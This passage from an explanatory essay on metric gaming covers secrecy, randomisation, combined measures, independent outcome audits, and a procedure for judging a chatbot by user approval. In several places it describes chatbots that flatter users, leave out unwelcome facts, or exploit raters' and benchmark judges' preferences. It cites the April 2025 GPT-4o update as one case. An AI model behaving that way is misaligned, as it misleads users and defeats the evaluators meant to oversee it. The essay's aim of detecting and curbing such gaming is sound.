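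Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge a decision or learn how to do better. European Union law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists secrecy and randomisation as ways to reduce gaming, but warns that a lack of transparency can make a metric seem unfair and reduce trust in it.

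Randomisation works less well when many users do it independently. If 30 schools each tossed a coin to decide which subject to reward, about 15 would choose maths. Someone selling teaching materials to all of them could specialise in maths and be fairly sure of half the market. The schools would have to share one coin toss to leave the seller uncertain enough to cover both subjects.

Choosing between two scores at random may not change how developers train AI models, because a training process that maximises average reward treats the random choice as it would treat the average of the two scores. Rotating the questions in a test is more useful because a model cannot rely on memorised answers. But if the same judges mark the new questions, a model can still exploit their preferences.

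### Combining measures that make different mistakes

A second measure can correct the first one's errors if it does not share them. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend combining a range of metrics with written or spoken accounts from the people affected. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. They reason that several measures are harder to game at once, but they offer no test of whether the change worked.

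If k measures have equally large errors and any two errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

(1 + (k − 1) × r)/k

times that of one measure. The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 chatbot versions, where a single measure gave an expected quality of 1.77 and perfect knowledge gave 2.51.

| Correlation between errors | Two measures | Five measures | Unlimited measures |
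|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 1.87 |

Two measures with independent errors do better than any number of measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. If one partner at the law firm rated a colleague on all seven criteria, a good impression could raise every rating, and the firm would have little more information than before. Asking clients about service and junior lawyers about mentoring would help more than adding an eighth criterion.

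An average may also give too much weight to a rare, very large error, such as the scoring fault in the earlier example that affected one chatbot version in a thousand. If a second measure has an equally rare but unrelated fault, only one version in a million will trigger both. A lab that ranked versions by the lower of their two scores would almost never release a faulty one. This protection disappears if the same trick inflates both scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theory of extreme selection covers only a single score, and they leave the best way of combining several to future research.

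Extra measures can also make a decision harder to check. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on poverty programmes run by officials who might be corrupt. Adding more signs of poverty to the rules could make the programmes worse at reaching poor people, because eligibility became harder to verify.

### Limiting who uses a score and how often people enter

If a score deteriorates because too many parties reward it, one response is to limit how many can use it. In the model of gaming, ten users without commitment each have an error of 0.80. If only two may use the score, each has an error of 0.50, and the burden of gaming falls by three-quarters.

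But the eight who lose access have an error of 1, so the total error across all ten rises from 8 to 9. A limit therefore makes most sense when gaming does a lot of harm or the excluded users have other good sources of information. For example, an employer that can test applicants' work loses little if a law prevents it from checking their credit scores.

Limiting who uses a metric requires control over access to it. A credit bureau can refuse to sell reports to employers, but a website that publicly ranks models cannot stop investors from reading the ranking. The website could publish less detail, for instance by grouping models into broad bands instead of ranking each one. This would reduce the reward for small gains within a band but increase the reward for crossing into the next one.

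Limiting entries deals with a narrower problem, the advantage from luck. In the arena example, the best of 27 equally good versions gained about 20 points from luck, while the best of three would gain only about 8. A developer could still compare 27 versions using its own panel and enter the top three. Luck with the panel would not carry over to the public vote, but any preference shared by the panel and the public would. A limit could also prevent a developer from entering models that really are different, whereas You-Rank-We-Rank would allow them.

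### Checking outcomes through someone with nothing to gain

The remedies described so far still rely on scores. An outcome audit checks whether people got what the score was meant to predict, such as a repaid loan or advice that turned out well. It can reveal an error that every selector shares if the auditor uses different evidence and does not benefit from a high score.

Such a check revealed a gap between official and patient-reported waiting times in England in the 2000s, when hospitals had to meet targets for how quickly they saw emergency patients. Official figures put the share seen within four hours at 90%, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Patients can misremember how long they waited, but they had no stake in the target. Thomas and Uminsky, who describe the case, report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances or cancelled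 planned operations to move staff to emergency departments.

If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who reports serious problems may lose the next contract. Bond issuers had similar power over rating agencies before 2008. Alternatively, all the companies could pay into a common fund. An independent body would assign auditors at random and pay them from the fund, so no company could reward a lenient auditor.

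An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own procedures. But if those procedures rely on user approval, the company could follow them perfectly and still release a chatbot that flatters users. To detect that, an auditor would have to examine how the chatbot affected users.

Outcome audits are slow and need a lot of data. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers about major personal decisions lead to serious harm, and an auditor wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor needs to follow up about 2,200 conversations with each version. The company may have replaced both versions by the time the results arrive.

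An audit can also become a target. On the freelance marketplace described earlier, private ratings stayed informative until the platform began showing them to future clients. Auditors can delay this loss of information by choosing cases at random and keeping them out of the company's training data. But if a ranking of audit results starts to attract customers and investors, the audit will need checks too.

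### Improving a metric or dropping it

Manheim traces bad metrics to four causes, which call for different responses. Sometimes people measure what is easy instead of what matters. Nutrition researchers, for example, could measure people's actual food intake or the nutrients in their bodies rather than rely on what people say they eat. In other cases a measure is relevant but only loosely related to the goal, and combining it with others may help.

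A metric can also reward something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. A teacher may notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and start giving marks for questions. Pupils will then ask pointless questions and disrupt the lesson. The teacher needs to understand why asking questions correlates with learning before rewarding it, and it may be better not to announce which behaviour earns marks.

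The last cause is an unclear or contradictory goal. Members of a committee may want a university to produce researchers, employable graduates and informed citizens, and then settle on a graduation rate that represents none of these well. Manheim recommends discussing the conflict openly and looking for a compromise everyone can accept. If they can't find one, using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

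Markets rarely have a committee that could hold this discussion. A chatbot's users, business customers and investors want different things, and none of them chose user approval as a common goal. Each can still decide whether to keep using approval as a metric. In the model of gaming, a party that keeps updating the weight it gives a score always does at least as well as one that ignores the score. But if two parties both give the score a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed it, their errors rise to 4, compared with 1 if they ignore it. Parties that cannot tell how much a score has deteriorated may therefore be better off dropping it.

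The choice also depends on what would replace the metric. Manheim's list of desirable properties includes low cost, speed, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption, and few alternatives have them all. Managers who drop a sales target and rely on their own impressions may reward the people they like. Another option is to keep the measurement but change its use. A hospital could stop basing managers' pay on waiting times but still record them to plan its staffing.

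### A procedure for the chatbot

A company whose chatbot is judged by user approval can apply these remedies together. It can start by listing everyone who selects on approval, including those outside the company.

| Selector | Form of approval it uses | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Raters' choices and thumbs-up data | How the chatbot answers |
| Release team | Users' reactions in a trial | Which version the public gets |
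| Business customers | Public ranking and staff usage | Which company gets the contract |
| Investors | Public ranking and revenue | Who can afford more training |

The next task is to find errors that these selectors share. The company could write 200 pairs of answers to realistic questions. Both answers in each pair would be equally clear, but one would leave out an unwelcome fact, such as that the café owner's plan omits rent. The company would then show the pairs to raters, trial users and people like those who vote in public rankings, and run them through its reward model. If the incomplete answer usually wins in all four tests, no later stage is likely to correct the mistake. If trial users prefer the complete answer, the release team has a useful check on the training.

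The company also needs to estimate the total pressure on the score. If the selectors work in sequence, it should count discarded versions, as in the earlier example of ten labs. If they work in parallel, it should add up what a higher score is worth. Suppose a rise of ten points in the ranking brings £3 million in contracts and £5 million in investment. Each point is worth £800,000, and a manager who thought only of contracts would underestimate the incentive to game the ranking by more than half. The company can track the number of versions and the value of a point to see whether the pressure is growing.

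A check outside the loop should use evidence that approval cannot influence. For instance, an independent team could contact a random sample of users three months after they asked about a major decision. Specialists who know the outcome and all the relevant facts would then judge whether the chatbot's advice was good given what it could have known at the time. The company should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a version, and should not train on the sampled conversations. Since the results take months, it also needs a quicker test before release, such as the 200 pairs, with new questions each time.

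Finally, someone must have the power to act on a bad result. Within the company, a named person should be able to block a release even when trial users like it. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the company went ahead because the trial results were good.

No company can stop its rivals from optimising for approval. A large customer could refuse contracts with developers that do not allow an outside check, and the operators of a public ranking could remove models that fail one. Governments could require the check for every company, so that none would lose business by agreeing to it. Until one of these things happens, customers and investors should expect the ranking to become less reliable as more money depends on it, and should test a chatbot on their own tasks before choosing it.
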